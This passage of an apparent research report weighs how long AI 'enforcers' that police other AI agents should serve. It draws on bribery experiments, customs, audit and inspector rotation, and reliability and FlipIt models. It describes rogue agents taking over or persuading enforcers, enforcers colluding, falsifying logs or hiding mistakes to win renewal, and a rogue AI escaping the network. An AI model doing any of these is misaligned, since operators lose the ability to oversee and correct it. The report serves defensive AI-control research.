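| Credentials and resources | Unneeded permissions, unearned trust, hidden copies | Reasoning from how access control works | Cancelled keys and new, narrower ones | Unlisted access, and other systems' dependence |
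| Model weights | Loss of safety through training in service | Self-trained models (Shao and colleagues); narrow retraining (Askin and colleagues) | Archived weights for changes in service; different weights for original faults | Traits that the incumbent passed on in training |
| Lineage and training process | Inherited traits that reviewers cannot see in the data | Number sequences (Tang and colleagues; Nief and colleagues); harmless prompts (Askin and colleagues) | A separately trained line that learns nothing from the incumbent | Tendencies common to several developers' models |

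## What rotation has done for honesty among human officials

Governments have long moved officials out of sensitive posts on a schedule. U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a review from a Norwegian anti-corruption research centre, traces the practice back to the Ottoman empire. Germany's interior ministry issued a directive in 1998 to move federal employees in posts prone to corruption, such as procurement, every five years. The results of such policies give some idea of whether replacing an AI enforcer would stop it from colluding with the agents it polices.

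No court will enforce a bribe, so the briber, who usually pays first, has to trust the official to deliver, and the official has to trust the briber to keep quiet. Repeated dealings make this trust possible, because each side can end a profitable arrangement if the other cheats. When a new official arrives, the briber has to start again with someone who might refuse the money, report the offer, or keep the money and do nothing. The new official also has less reason to cooperate, since she will soon move on and cannot collect more bribes from the same person.

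An AI enforcer has no obvious use for cash, but something similar could develop on section 4. Without either side proposing a deal, an enforcer that keeps notes could learn to go easy on a customer who complains about every freeze and rates every release highly.

### The bribery experiments

In *Staff Rotation*, Abbink (1999) tested the effect of rotation with a laboratory game. Each round pairs a player acting as a firm with one acting as an official. The firm can pay a fee of 2 talers, the game's currency, to offer a bribe of 1 to 9 talers. If the official accepts, she receives three times the bribe. She then makes either an honest decision, which gives both players 36 talers, or a harmful one, which gives the firm 56 and the official 30 but takes 3 talers from each of the 16 other participants. Every accepted bribe carries a 0.3 per cent chance of discovery, which wipes out both players'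 earnings and ends their game.

Suppose the firm offers 6 talers. If the official accepts and makes the harmful decision, both players end the round with 48. If she accepts but decides honestly, she gets 54 and the firm gets 28. In a single round, she therefore earns 6 talers more by cheating the firm, and a firm that foresees this should offer nothing. If the same two players meet every round, she has a reason to keep the bargain, because she can earn 48 talers a round instead of 36 for as long as it lasts.

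Abbink had 54 participants, mostly students, play 30 rounds, each with a randomly chosen partner, and compared them with 18 fixed pairs from an earlier study. Firms with changing partners offered an average of 1.65 talers per round, 44 per cent less than the 2.93 offered in fixed pairs. Officials with changing partners made the harmful decision in 14.3 per cent of rounds, 67 per cent less often than officials in fixed pairs, who made it in 43.3 per cent. They were no more likely to reject a bribe, but they were less likely to give anything in return.

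This form of rotation is much more thorough than a term limit. An enforcer with a 12-month term would deal with the same agents every day for a year, which is closer to Abbink's fixed pairs. To match his random pairs, the operator would have to send each case to one of the 12 enforcers at random. Every enforcer would then need access to every section, so the operator would be giving each of them more power in order to make them harder to influence.

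It is unclear whether less frequent rotation works. *Staff Rotation as the Anti-corruption Tool* (2014), a Czech study, varied the number of rounds between rotations in a modified version of the game. The interval made no difference. Bribery was less common without rotation than with it, which contradicts Abbink's result.

Other experiments support Abbink's findings about officials, but not always those about firms. Fišar, Krčál and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Staff-rotation in Public Administration on the Decision to Bribe*, studied officials who had committed to returning the favour if they took a bribe. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but it led officials to accept fewer bribes and make fewer harmful decisions. The firms' persistence fits a quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people usually choose the best option but make more mistakes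 when those mistakes reduce their payoff only slightly.

Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found a similar split. In both countries, officials with changing partners were more likely to take the bribe and give nothing back. German firms responded by offering fewer and smaller bribes, but Chinese firms showed no significant change. According to U4, Bühren attributes the difference to *guanxi*, strong social ties of reciprocity and trust, which may lead a Chinese firm to expect a favour even from an official it does not know.

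If AI enforcers resemble these officials, rogue agents may keep trying to win over each replacement. The benefit of rotation would then depend on how the replacement responds.

### Customs officers

Customs services have been especially keen on rotation. In 2016, 13 of the 20 countries that reported to a G20 working group said they used it. Many customs officers work in remote places with wide discretion and little supervision, and a trader who crosses the same border every week has good reason to befriend them.

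The evidence that rotation works in customs is thin. U4 cites a 2017 review that found no qualitative or quantitative field studies of its effect. In the most striking success, Moldova's customs administration rotated 80 per cent of staff at its Cahul office in 2002 and reported that the office then collected more revenue in one week than in the previous month. But the administration was judging its own policy, and one week may not be typical. In Kenya, 70 per cent of 107 customs workers agreed that rotation had helped revenue collection, but that figure measures only opinion.

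Some corrupt networks survive rotation. Serbia moved its customs officers around in the 1990s, but the networks quickly adapted to the new border crossings. In Shenzhen, China, several rounds of rotation failed to end corruption in one customs division, which had copied its bribery practices from other divisions. Rotation can even spread corruption, because officers take their methods and contacts with them. The same could happen if the operator swaps the AI enforcers on sections 4 and 9 without clearing their notes.

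Intermediaries, such as customs brokers, offer another way around rotation. U4 describes an economic model by Bayar in which befriending each new officer costs a single trader too much, but a broker can spread the cost over many clients. Under some conditions, rotation increases corruption in this model. Bayar's remedy is to rotate officers so often that brokers give up too. The computing network could also have brokers, such as a support agent that files appeals for many customers. It might learn which wording gets a frozen process released, and it would still be there after the enforcer was replaced.

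Officials have also abused the rotation system. In Benin, customs officers paid bribes to get lucrative posts, then took more bribes to recover the cost. In Mexico, a secretary in the customs administration sold the secret rotation schedule to organised criminals, who could then tell which officers were working where. U4 warns that corrupt superiors can use transfers to punish subordinates who refuse to take part in corruption.

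An AI enforcer is unlikely to pay for a better post, but the people who manage the schedule could still misuse it. Someone on the operator's staff might sell the date when an untried successor takes over section 4, or a manager might retire an enforcer early for being too strict with a favoured customer.

### Auditors

Companies pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to keep their clients happy. Some countries therefore limit how long the same audit partner, the person in charge of an audit, can serve one client. In the United States, the limit is five years.

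Lennox, Wu and Zhang, in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, studied this policy in China, using data on the corrections that companies made to their accounts as a result of an audit. ACCA (2018), a professional body for accountants, reports that they found corrections after 75 per cent of audits in a new partner's first year, compared with 66 per cent in years that rotation did not affect. Nearly twice as many corrections lowered profits as raised them, and the average reduction was 16.2 per cent.

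The correction rate was 77 per cent in the departing partner's final year, before any newcomer had arrived. Departing partners may be stricter because they know a successor will soon read their files, which supporters of rotation call a peer review effect. If so, part of the benefit comes from the expectation of being checked. The operator could create the same expectation without replacing any of the 12 enforcers, by having a different system review a random sample of their decisions.

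Studies of American audits are less favourable to rotation. CPA Practice Advisor (2020), a trade publication, describes two that found no significant fall in the quality of financial reporting over a partner's five years and little or no evidence that a new partner improved it. One found some signs of worse audits under a new partner, perhaps because the newcomer knew less about the client. Quality might still have fallen if partners had stayed for 15 years, so these results do not show that the limit is useless. One researcher on the Chinese study suggests that rotation matters more in China because long relationships between auditors and clients there may encourage collusion.

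Newcomers may also miss fraud. In 2004, Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy compared American companies that regulators had cited for fraudulent accounts with companies with clean records. Fraud was more likely in the first three years of an audit firm's work for a client, and they found no evidence that it became more likely after a long relationship. Their study concerned changes of audit firm, which disrupt knowledge of the client more than a change of partner within a firm. Inexperience may not fully explain this, because a company planning fraud might look for a new auditor first.

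Audit partners can often return to a client after a cooling-off period. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* found that returning partners tended to treat their former clients more favourably, and that partners were more likely to return when the client had suffered larger corrections just before the cooling-off period ended. A similar problem could arise under section 4 if customers found the successor too strict and persuaded the operator to bring back the old enforcer with its notes intact.

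### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Resident inspectors at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) are in a position similar to that of the enforcer in section 4. Each works full-time at one nuclear site and usually lives nearby. According to the NRC (2022), inspectors must disclose any existing relationships with plant staff, and the agency discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees. It also limits how long they can stay at one site.

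The NRC's *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (1997) describes the early history of the limit, which the agency has changed several times.

| Year of change | Maximum stay | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1981 | 3 years | Protect objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | Trouble recruiting and retaining inspectors |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | Moving costs and loss of experienced staff |
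| 1988 | 5 years | Protect objectivity and bring in a fresh view |
| 1997–98 | 7 years | Budget savings |
| 2025 | 10 years | Continued difficulty in filling posts |

The limit was removed in 1984, after a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, titled *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation*. GAO estimated that a move would cost the average inspector $7,700, and the NRC had not yet enforced the limit because it feared resignations. Inspectors also needed one to two years to get to know a plant, so a short stay left them little time to work at full proficiency. In 1988, the NRC decided that it wanted a limit again.

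Four of the five changes in the table loosened the rule, mostly to save money or keep staff, so they are weak evidence that inspectors remain objective for longer than the NRC once thought. In 1997, the agency said only that the five-year limit "appears to have contributed" to objectivity. The NRC made the latest extension, in *Staff Requirements* (2025), because of staff shortages. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) reports that NRC staff also considered objectivity and concluded that existing safeguards could detect any loss of it. If they are right, a fixed limit is less necessary. The case for limiting an AI enforcer's term depends on the opposite assumption, that the operator may not notice when it goes wrong.

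The inspector general also found that in 2024 the NRC kept a strict seven-year maximum in one set of guidance while introducing exceptions in another. The inspector general concluded that such inconsistency could damage confidence in the regulator and contribute to the appearance of a conflict of interest. The NRC resolved the inconsistency by dropping the strict maximum.

The NRC's current reactor manual (2026) limits an inspector's stay at one site to 10 years. A regional administrator can extend a stay that ends in winter or early spring until the summer, but any other extension needs approval from the director of the NRC's reactor office. An inspector must normally spend at least four years in other assignments before returning to a site. Promotion at the same site does not restart the 10-year period, which closes a human version of the "Model A.1" loophole.

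The NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) also requires resident inspectors at certain facilities that handle nuclear fuel to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site, "to enhance objectivity". The visits are meant to show inspectors how things are done elsewhere before they come to see their own site's habits as normal. An operator could easily run a similar check on an AI enforcer by regularly giving it cases from other sections and comparing its decisions with those of the enforcers there.

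### Bank supervisors who take turns

Many American banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, which take turns examining them on a fixed schedule. In a 2014 study, Sumit Agarwal and three co-authors used this arrangement to compare how the two supervisors rated the same banks. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did, although both applied the same rules. State supervisors partly offset this by raising ratings more often. Their leniency was associated with higher rates of bank failure.

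Agarwal and his co-authors linked the difference to the weight that state and federal supervisors gave to local economic conditions and, to some extent, to their resources. They found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient out of self-interest, such as the hope of a job in banking. Rotation can therefore expose a gap in standards even when everyone is honest.

The operator could use alternation in the same way. If two enforcers with different designs took turns on section 4 and one froze twice as many agents as the other, the operator would know that at least one of them was applying the rules wrongly, though not which. But a published schedule would let a rogue agent wait for the more lenient enforcer. The operator could avoid this by having both enforcers judge the same sample of cases at the same time, with only one in charge.

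### Whether a new copy counts as a stranger

None of these studies involved AI, so whether their findings apply to AI enforcers is a matter of argument. Rotation among people works largely because the newcomer is a stranger whose reactions the briber cannot predict. A fresh copy of the same model, however, may respond to the same offer in the same way. If a rogue agent has spent months finding a message that persuades the enforcer on section 4 to release a frozen process, that message will probably work on a fresh copy on its first day.

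Abbink's results suggest how a briber might use such knowledge. When an official made the harmful decision that a firm wanted, the firm offered more in the next round than it did after an honest decision. With changing partners, the average difference was 1.20 talers, even though the next official was usually someone else. The firms apparently treated one official's behaviour as a clue to how others would behave. This clue is weak when the officials are people, but it would be very good if they were all copies of one model.

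In one respect, AI enforcers should be easier to separate from their contacts than people are. A customs officer who moves to a new post remembers old friends and can still take their calls, but an operator can wipe an AI enforcer's memory. If the enforcer had learned that a customer gives high ratings for leniency, the wipe could end the lenient treatment even if the model stayed the same, at least until the enforcer learned this again.

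The prospect of leaving may also matter less to an AI. An official in Abbink's game gained nothing from bribes that a firm paid to her successor. An AI enforcer with goals of its own might value a benefit to its successor as much as a benefit to itself, if the successor shared those goals. It would then have a reason to keep a bargain beyond the end of its term. This is speculative, but it is another argument against choosing a successor that closely resembles the incumbent.

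The benefits found among auditors would also be weaker if an AI's successor were similar to it. A new audit partner can notice errors the old one overlooked, partly because two people seldom have the same blind spots. A copy of the incumbent would probably agree with its decisions, including the wrong ones. If the incumbent knew that a copy would replace it, it would have less reason to be careful in its final months.

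A model from a separate line should have less in common with the one it replaces, though the coding experiments showed that rival developers' models can share some weaknesses. Replacing a model with another that has the same weaknesses might resemble the rotation in Shenzhen, where other divisions had the same bad habits.

Before installing a candidate, the operator could test it in a simulation, using logged messages that persuaded the incumbent to release agents it should have kept frozen. Suppose there are 100 such messages. If 90 of them also persuaded the candidate, replacing the incumbent would do little to disrupt a rogue agent that knew them. If only 5 did, the rogue agent would have to find new wording for most of its requests. Even then, the candidate might not be harder to fool in general, because the test includes only messages that worked on the incumbent.

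## Setting the length of a term

An operator who has found a suitably different successor must still decide when to install it. Every changeover takes staff time and is followed by a period when the new enforcer is still learning its section, but waiting too long may leave a failed enforcer in charge. Engineers face a similar trade-off in deciding how often to replace a machine part, as do security staff in deciding how often to change a password. Their models also apply to the 12 enforcers. The inputs below are illustrative because nobody has measured how often an AI enforcer fails. All costs are given as multiples of the cost of one planned replacement.

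### Failures that the operator notices at once

Suppose the enforcer on section 4 fails by freezing every process it sees. Customers complain within minutes, and the operator installs a successor the same day. Scheduled replacement cannot shorten a failure like this, but it can prevent some of them if enforcers become less reliable with age and a planned replacement costs less than an emergency one.

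Reliability theory, the branch of engineering that studies when things break, has an age-replacement model for this case. The operator replaces each enforcer when it fails or when it reaches age T, whichever comes first. R(T) is the chance that an enforcer survives to age T, and F(T) = 1 − R(T) is the chance that it fails before then. If a planned replacement costs c_p and a failure costs c_f, the average cost per month is:

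C(T) = [c_p R(T) + c_f F(T)] / ∫₀ᵀ R(t) dt

The numerator is the expected cost of ending one enforcer's service, and the integral is the expected length of that service.

Engineers often describe lifetimes with a Weibull distribution, which has two parameters, shape and scale. With a shape of 2 and a scale of 24 months, R(t) = e^(−(t/24)²). The hazard rate, the chance that a system still sound today fails in the next short interval, then rises in proportion to age. It is about 0.3 per cent a month after one month of service, 2.8 per cent after eight months and 8.3 per cent after 24.

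Suppose a planned replacement causes a loss of 1 and a failure causes a loss of 10. With 8-month terms, 89.5 per cent of enforcers complete their term and 10.5 per cent fail first, so the expected loss per enforcer is 1.95. Enforcers serve 7.7 months on average, so the loss is 0.25 a month. With no schedule, every enforcer serves until it fails, after 21.3 months on average, and the loss is 0.47 a month.

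The best term for these inputs is roughly eight months. The operator should keep an incumbent until the hazard rate multiplied by the extra cost of a failure reaches the average monthly cost. At eight months, the hazard rate is 2.8 per cent and the extra cost is 9, which gives 0.25. If a failure cost 100 instead of 10, the best term would fall to about 2.4 months. If it cost 2, the best term would be about 26 months, and the schedule would save only 3 per cent.

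The result depends entirely on enforcers becoming more likely to fail as they age. If the hazard rate is constant at one failure per 24 months, an old enforcer is as reliable as a new one, so replacing it early has no benefit. Eight-month terms would then cost 0.52 a month, against 0.42 with no schedule, and no finite term would do better than having no schedule.

Scheduled replacement does harm if new enforcers are the most likely to fail. With a Weibull shape of 0.5, about 18 per cent of enforcers fail in their first month, and the survivors become steadily less likely to fail. Eight-month terms would then cost 0.90 a month, compared with 0.21 for leaving each enforcer in place until it fails. ReliaWiki's *Optimum Replacement Time Example*, a page for reliability engineers, calls preventive replacement "unwise" whenever the hazard rate is constant or falling.

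It is unclear which pattern an AI enforcer would follow. If the weights are frozen, any ageing would have to come from whatever builds up around them. The experiments on drift covered only dozens of steps or rounds, so they are weak evidence about months of enforcement. A new enforcer may also make most of its mistakes in its first weeks, much as fraud was more common in the early years of an audit firm's work for a client. If the hazard rate fell for two months and then rose slowly, a two-month term would be a bad choice, because the operator would replace each enforcer when it was most reliable.

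### Failures that nobody notices

Suppose a rogue agent takes over the enforcer on section 4 and leaves it working normally, except that the enforcer ignores one family of rogue agents. This hidden compromise lasts until the operator replaces the enforcer.

Let such takeovers happen at a constant rate of λ per month, with no ageing at all. Over a term of T months, an enforcer stays sound for (1 − e^(−λT))/λ months on average. The share of time it spends compromised is therefore:

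1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

If λ is 1/24, or one takeover per 24 months of sound service, an enforcer is compromised for an average of 15 per cent of an 8-month term and 4 per cent of a 2-month term. After 20 months, an enforcer that is still sound is no more likely than a new one to be taken over in the next month, but there is a 57 per cent chance that it has already been taken over. Scheduled replacement can therefore be useful even if enforcers do not become more vulnerable with age.

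To find the best term, the operator needs to put a price on the damage from compromise. If a replacement costs 1 and each month of compromise also costs 1, the total monthly cost is 1/T plus the share of time compromised. This total is lowest when e^(−λT)(1 + λT) = 1 − λk, where k is the cost of a replacement divided by the cost of a month's compromise. Here k is 1, and the best term is about 7.7 months. This is close to the 8 months in the age-replacement example, but the match is a coincidence of the inputs.

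| Term | Monthly cost when the operator notices failures and they grow likelier with age | Share of time compromised when nobody notices | Monthly cost of hidden compromise, including replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.53 | 4% | 0.54 |
| 4 months | 0.31 | 8% | 0.33 |
| 8 months | 0.25 | 15% | 0.27 |
| 12 months | 0.27 | 21% | 0.30 |
| 24 months | 0.37 | 37% | 0.41 |
| No schedule | 0.47 | 100% in the long run | 1.00 in the long run |

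The operator does not need to find the best term exactly. With hidden compromise, any term between 5 and 12 months costs less than 10% more than the best one. If takeovers were actually four times as frequent, the best term would be 4.4 months, so a guess of 7.7 would be off by less than a factor of two. More costly damage also shortens the best term, to about 2.3 months if a month of compromise cost 10.

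At the other extreme, if λk is 1 or more, scheduled replacement isn't worthwhile at any term length. On average, a successor is taken over before its sound service has repaid the cost of installing it, so the operator should spend the money on making enforcers harder to take over.

All of this assumes that replacing an enforcer removes the compromise. If half of all compromises survived the changeover, an enforcer with 8-month terms would be compromised 34 per cent of the time instead of 15 per cent. Improving the replacement process may therefore do more good than shortening the term.

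How much a 15 per cent chance of compromise per enforcer endangers the whole fleet depends on how many enforcers an attacker needs. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) describes two cases from security research: an attacker must take over every resource, or a single one is enough. If the 12 enforcers are compromised independently, the chance that all of them are compromised at a given moment is about one in eight billion, while the chance that at least one is compromised is 86 per cent. Two-month terms would lower the second figure to 39 per cent, which is still high if a rogue agent can escape the network through any section.

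### Whether to announce the date

The analysis so far assumes that takeovers happen at random, but a rogue agent can choose when to attempt one. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this problem as a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a password or a server. Either player can move to seize it at any time. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player learns who held the resource only by making a move. Each player's score is the share of time it holds the resource, minus a fixed penalty for each move, averaged over time.

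In section 4, the operator moves by replacing the enforcer and the rogue agent moves by taking it over. If the attacker gets no information about when replacements happen, the operator does best with equal terms and a secret starting point. Van Dijk and colleagues proved that this schedule beats any with random gaps and the same average rate, as long as the attacker moves at regular intervals or at random ones drawn from a fixed distribution. Uneven terms give less protection for the same number of replacements. With λ at 1/24, alternating terms of 4 and 12 months would leave the enforcer compromised 18 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for terms of 8 months each, because the long terms add more compromised time than the short ones save.

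The answer changes if the attacker can learn when the last replacement took place. A rogue agent might notice that a message that used to get its processes released has stopped working. If every term lasts eight months, the agent can then work out every future replacement date, attack just after each one, and control the enforcer for nearly the whole term. The operator would be paying for replacements that provide almost no protection.

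Many organisations have reset passwords on this kind of schedule. In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues applied the game to a company that resets email passwords every 90 days. Against an attacker who can tell when a stolen password stops working, the company's share of control is zero. They recommend resetting passwords at random intervals instead.

The simplest random schedule gives every day the same chance of a replacement, so knowing the last replacement date doesn't help predict the next. But it sometimes replaces an enforcer that was only just installed, and sometimes leaves one in place for years. In simulations by Van Dijk and colleagues, a fixed minimum wait followed by a random delay did better, raising the defender's score by 15 to 140 per cent. Nobody has shown which random schedule is best.

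An operator could adapt this by drawing each term at random from between 5 and 11 months. If takeovers happen at random, the enforcer would be compromised 15.5 per cent of the time, barely worse than with fixed 8-month terms. If replacement were equally likely every day, with the same average term, the figure would be 25 per cent. The operator could keep the actual replacement dates secret but publish the 11-month maximum, so that outsiders can check that no enforcer serves longer. The date becomes easier to predict towards the end of a long term, because anyone who knows when an enforcer entered service also knows that it will be gone after month 11.

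Secret dates are of limited use when attacks are easy. In the password example, a reset costs the company about $17 and control of an account is worth $2 a day. Bowers and colleagues stress that these are rough assumptions. If a stolen password costs the attacker $20, random resets every 10 days on average make the attack unprofitable, so a rational attacker gives up. If it costs $4, the company's best random policy is to reset only about every 289 days, and the attacker keeps most of the account's value. A rogue agent whose old message works on each new copy of the enforcer is like the $4 attacker. A successor less similar to its predecessor would be harder for the agent to attack.

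An operator can also replace enforcers so often that attacking them is never worthwhile, whether or not anyone knows the dates. Bowers and colleagues illustrate this with a company that has 10,000 secret keys. Stealing all of them costs an attacker $10,000 and brings in $4 per key per year, so the attack takes three months to pay for itself. Changing the keys slightly more often than every three months removes the profit, at a cost of about $4 per key per year. An attacker that cannot time its theft will strike halfway through an interval on average, so changing the keys every six months is enough.

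This works against a thief who wants steady income. But a rogue AI might need control of section 4 for only an hour, to copy itself somewhere else, and would find even that brief a takeover worthwhile. FlipIt scores players by their share of time in control, so it is a poor guide when one brief failure could be disastrous. It also treats control as all or nothing, whereas an attacker might corrupt an enforcer's handling of one customer and leave the rest alone. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) extends the game by adding insiders, who on section 4 might include a staff member with access to the secret schedule.

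### Replacing on evidence of drift

The operator could inspect each enforcer regularly and replace it when something looks wrong instead of on a set date, which avoids discarding sound enforcers. Bowers and colleagues likewise advise defenders to monitor their systems, because any information about the attacker's moves helps them time their own.

Suppose the operator inspects the enforcer on section 4 every month, sets no maximum term, and catches an existing compromise with probability p at each inspection. A compromise then lasts about 1/p − 0.5 months. If p is 50 per cent, the enforcer is compromised 6 per cent of the time, much less than under 8-month terms. If p is 10 per cent, it is compromised 28 per cent of the time. Monthly inspections do about as well as 8-month terms when p is 20 per cent, which does not seem very demanding.

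But the calculation assumes that a compromise missed in March is just as likely to be found in April. Some faults may be invisible to the inspection however often the operator repeats it, for example because they appear only when a particular agent makes a request. Suppose a fifth of compromises involve such faults. With no maximum term, an enforcer with an invisible fault stays in service indefinitely, and in the long run section 4 will almost certainly have such an enforcer. With 8-month terms, invisible faults alone would leave section 4 with a compromised enforcer only about 3 per cent of the time.

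Inspection can also come too late if an enforcer collapses suddenly, as the customer-service agent in Shao and colleagues' study did. It can also rely on false evidence, since a compromised enforcer may falsify its logs, and a customer who finds a sound enforcer too strict may flood the operator with complaints until the enforcer looks faulty.

The sensible arrangement is for the operator to remove each enforcer by a fixed date, or earlier if the evidence warrants it. A good inspection record would then justify a longer maximum term, but not an unlimited one.

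Scheduled retirement also produces evidence, because the operator can run tests on a retired enforcer that would be too disruptive on a live section. If λ is 1/24, about 28 per cent of enforcers will be compromised after eight months, so the operator should expect to find three or four among the first 12 to retire. Finding none would be encouraging but far from conclusive. Even if the tests never miss, that result is compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a takeover rate as high as one per 32 months. The tests also could not measure the hazard rate in month 20, because no enforcer would have served that long. An operator who wants to lengthen the term might first let one or two enforcers on less important sections serve longer than the rest.

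### How long a cryptographic key may serve

Security staff already set fixed terms for cryptographic keys, the secret numbers used to encrypt data and prove identity. A key can be stolen without anyone noticing, much as an AI that polices other AIs could be compromised without anyone noticing. The American standards agency NIST publishes the best-known guidance, Barker's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2020), which calls the period during which a key may be used its cryptoperiod.

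Cryptomathic's *Overview of NIST Key Management Recommendations on Key Types and Crypto Periods* lists what a well-chosen cryptoperiod should limit:

- the amount of material protected by one key that an attacker can analyse
- the damage if someone steals that key
- the use of any particular algorithm
- the time available to break through the defences around the key
- the period in which an accidental disclosure could expose information
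- the time available for code-breaking that needs heavy computation

Most of the factors in NIST's guidance have a counterpart on section 4. A rogue agent can study the enforcer's past decisions for patterns, probe the defences around it, and use whatever leaks from its notes. The damage from a takeover depends on what the section contains, so an enforcer that guards the backups should serve a shorter term than one that guards test machines. Under the guidance, organisations should also consider the threat, including who the adversaries are and what skill and money they have.

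According to Fortytwo, a site that summarises the guidance, organisations sometimes set a cryptoperiod as a maximum amount of data instead of a length of time. An enforcer's term could similarly be set as a maximum number of decisions. If section 4 produces 10,000 decisions a month and section 9 only 500, a rogue agent learns far more from a month on section 4. With a limit of 80,000 decisions, the enforcer on section 4 would be retired after eight months. The enforcer on section 9 would take more than 13 years to reach the same limit, so the operator would need to set an end date as well.

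*Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* lists NIST's suggested periods for using a cryptographic key, most of which are one to two years. NIST suggests about a year for a master key, from which an organisation derives other keys, and a single transaction for some temporary keys. These periods should not be applied directly to AI enforcers. Replacing a key loses no experience and costs about a dollar in the example by Bowers and colleagues, whereas a new enforcer has to learn its section and may make mistakes while it does so. An enforcer's best term could therefore be longer than a key's, but it could also be shorter because an enforcer can do much more damage.

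### Behaviour in the last term

A person who knows that a job is ending may stop trying. Studies of term limits for politicians have measured this effect.

*Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) compared American governors between 1950 and 2000. Governors in their final permitted term may differ from others in ability as well as motive, because they have usually been re-elected. To separate the two, the paper used states that changed their limit from one term to two. First-term governors under both limits had won one election, but only those under the two-term limit could run again.

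The study found that under governors who could run again, spending per person was nearly 5 per cent lower, taxes were about 4 per cent lower, and the state's economy grew almost 0.7 percentage points faster each year. Lower taxes and spending are a debatable sign of good government. The researchers used them as measures because earlier work had found that voters punish governors for rapid increases, so a governor who wants re-election has a reason to avoid such increases.

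The study also found that, among governors who could not run again, those in a second term had lower spending, taxes and borrowing costs than those in a first. This benefit of longer service was about as large as the benefit of being able to run again. It came partly from experience and partly from voters having removed weaker governors, but Alt and colleagues could not tell how much came from each. They conclude that the length of a limit matters, as well as its existence. A single short term loses the benefits of longer service and of being able to run again.

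State legislators also do less in their last term. In 14 American states with limits of three or more terms, members who could not run again missed about 27 per cent more votes, sponsored about 6 per cent fewer bills and did less committee work than in their own earlier terms. Because each legislator is compared with himself or herself, fixed differences in ability cannot explain the drop. It was larger where the limit lasted for life than where members could return after a break. Their voting positions hardly changed, with no general move towards the extremes or the centre. The drop was in visible effort, and legislators may have spent the time on other useful work.

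Whether an AI enforcer would show a last-term effect depends on why it behaved well before. If its good conduct comes entirely from its training, and its weights are frozen, an approaching retirement date gives it no reason to change. The effect requires an enforcer that knows roughly when it will leave, wants something that continued service would bring, and has been behaving well partly in order to stay. What it wants could be more computing power or the chance to keep pursuing whatever goal it has.

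For an enforcer of that kind, a single fixed term removes the incentive from the first day, as it did for governors under a one-term limit. The operator could restore it by allowing renewal after a good review. But reviewers can reward only what they see, so an enforcer that wanted to stay would have a reason to hide its mistakes and avoid annoying customers. Voters may be able to weed out poor governors because they can see some of the results, but an operator who renews the enforcers with the cleanest records may end up keeping those that are best at concealment.

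A better response is to ensure that an enforcer's conduct still has consequences after its service ends. The prospect of inspection can counter the last-term effect, as it seemed to among departing audit partners in China. It would do so for an AI enforcer only if the AI cared about the result, for example because the findings would influence how the operator trained later models.

Keeping the replacement date secret from the incumbent should also help, and the random terms that protect against timed attacks would already do this. The date may be hard to hide, because an enforcer reads logs as part of its job and might notice its successor's accounts and test traffic. An enforcer that intended harm might also respond to an uncertain date by acting early, but it would then have fewer special permissions, and staff would still be checking its decisions closely.

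## Keeping expertise when an enforcer is replaced

After eight months on section 4, an enforcer has made about 80,000 decisions. It can tell the real backup software from a rogue agent that imitates it, and it has learned that one customer's month-end tests look like an attack but are harmless. A successor without this knowledge will freeze harmless programs and miss some dangerous ones until it learns the section itself.

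When people leave a job, they take much of their expertise with them. If an enforcer's weights are frozen, everything it learns in service is stored outside them, as text, settings or small programs. The operator can copy all of it, but the copy may be of little use to a different model.

Case records transfer most easily. The logs of what each agent did, what the enforcer decided and how the case ended are ordinary files that any successor can read.

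Alarm thresholds are just as easy to copy but may not work the same way with a new model. Suppose the incumbent scores each process for danger from 0 to 100 and freezes the 1 per cent that score above 80. A successor that tends to give higher scores might freeze 3 per cent at the same threshold. The operator would have to set a new threshold by running the successor on old cases with known outcomes.

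Knowledge of a particular adversary is harder to pass on. The incumbent may handle a rogue agent well because it has notes from 50 earlier encounters with that agent, even though the pattern that connects them isn't written down. The operator can copy all the notes to the replacement but may not know which ones matter.

Any model the operator installs will have general skills, such as reading unfamiliar code. But if the incumbent kept training in service, its weights also hold skills that are not documented in any file. To keep those skills, the operator would have to keep the weights or train the successor on the incumbent's output, and that training can pass on hidden traits through subliminal learning.

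### What turnover has cost human institutions

In the early 1990s, 21 American states adopted term limits for legislators. *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Carey, Niemi and colleagues, 2006) used a 2002 survey of legislators in all 50 states and found that the limits gave governors and the bureaucracy more power over legislation and weakened party leaders and committee chairs. An earlier book by Carey, Niemi and Powell also listed "possibly legislative staffers" among those who gained.

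The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Limits* attributes part of the shift to inexperience, because new legislators know less about the issues than the officials they deal with. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Report chronicles downside of term limits* (2006) describes a study in which three organisations that support state legislators also concluded that limits had made legislatures less effective. Those organisations have a stake in the question, but the survey by Carey and colleagues suggests the same.

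Influence in these states moved towards people whom the term limits did not cover. The same could happen on the computing network. If one AI system keeps the case notes for all 12 enforcers and stays in place through every changeover, each new enforcer will depend on it, and that system may become entrenched instead of the enforcers.

*Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) measures the harm from turnover more directly. It studies Brazil, where new mayors have wide discretion over the staff of municipal schools. The paper compares municipalities where the mayor's party barely lost an election with those where it barely won. The outcome of such a close election is close to chance, so later differences between the two groups probably come from the change of party.

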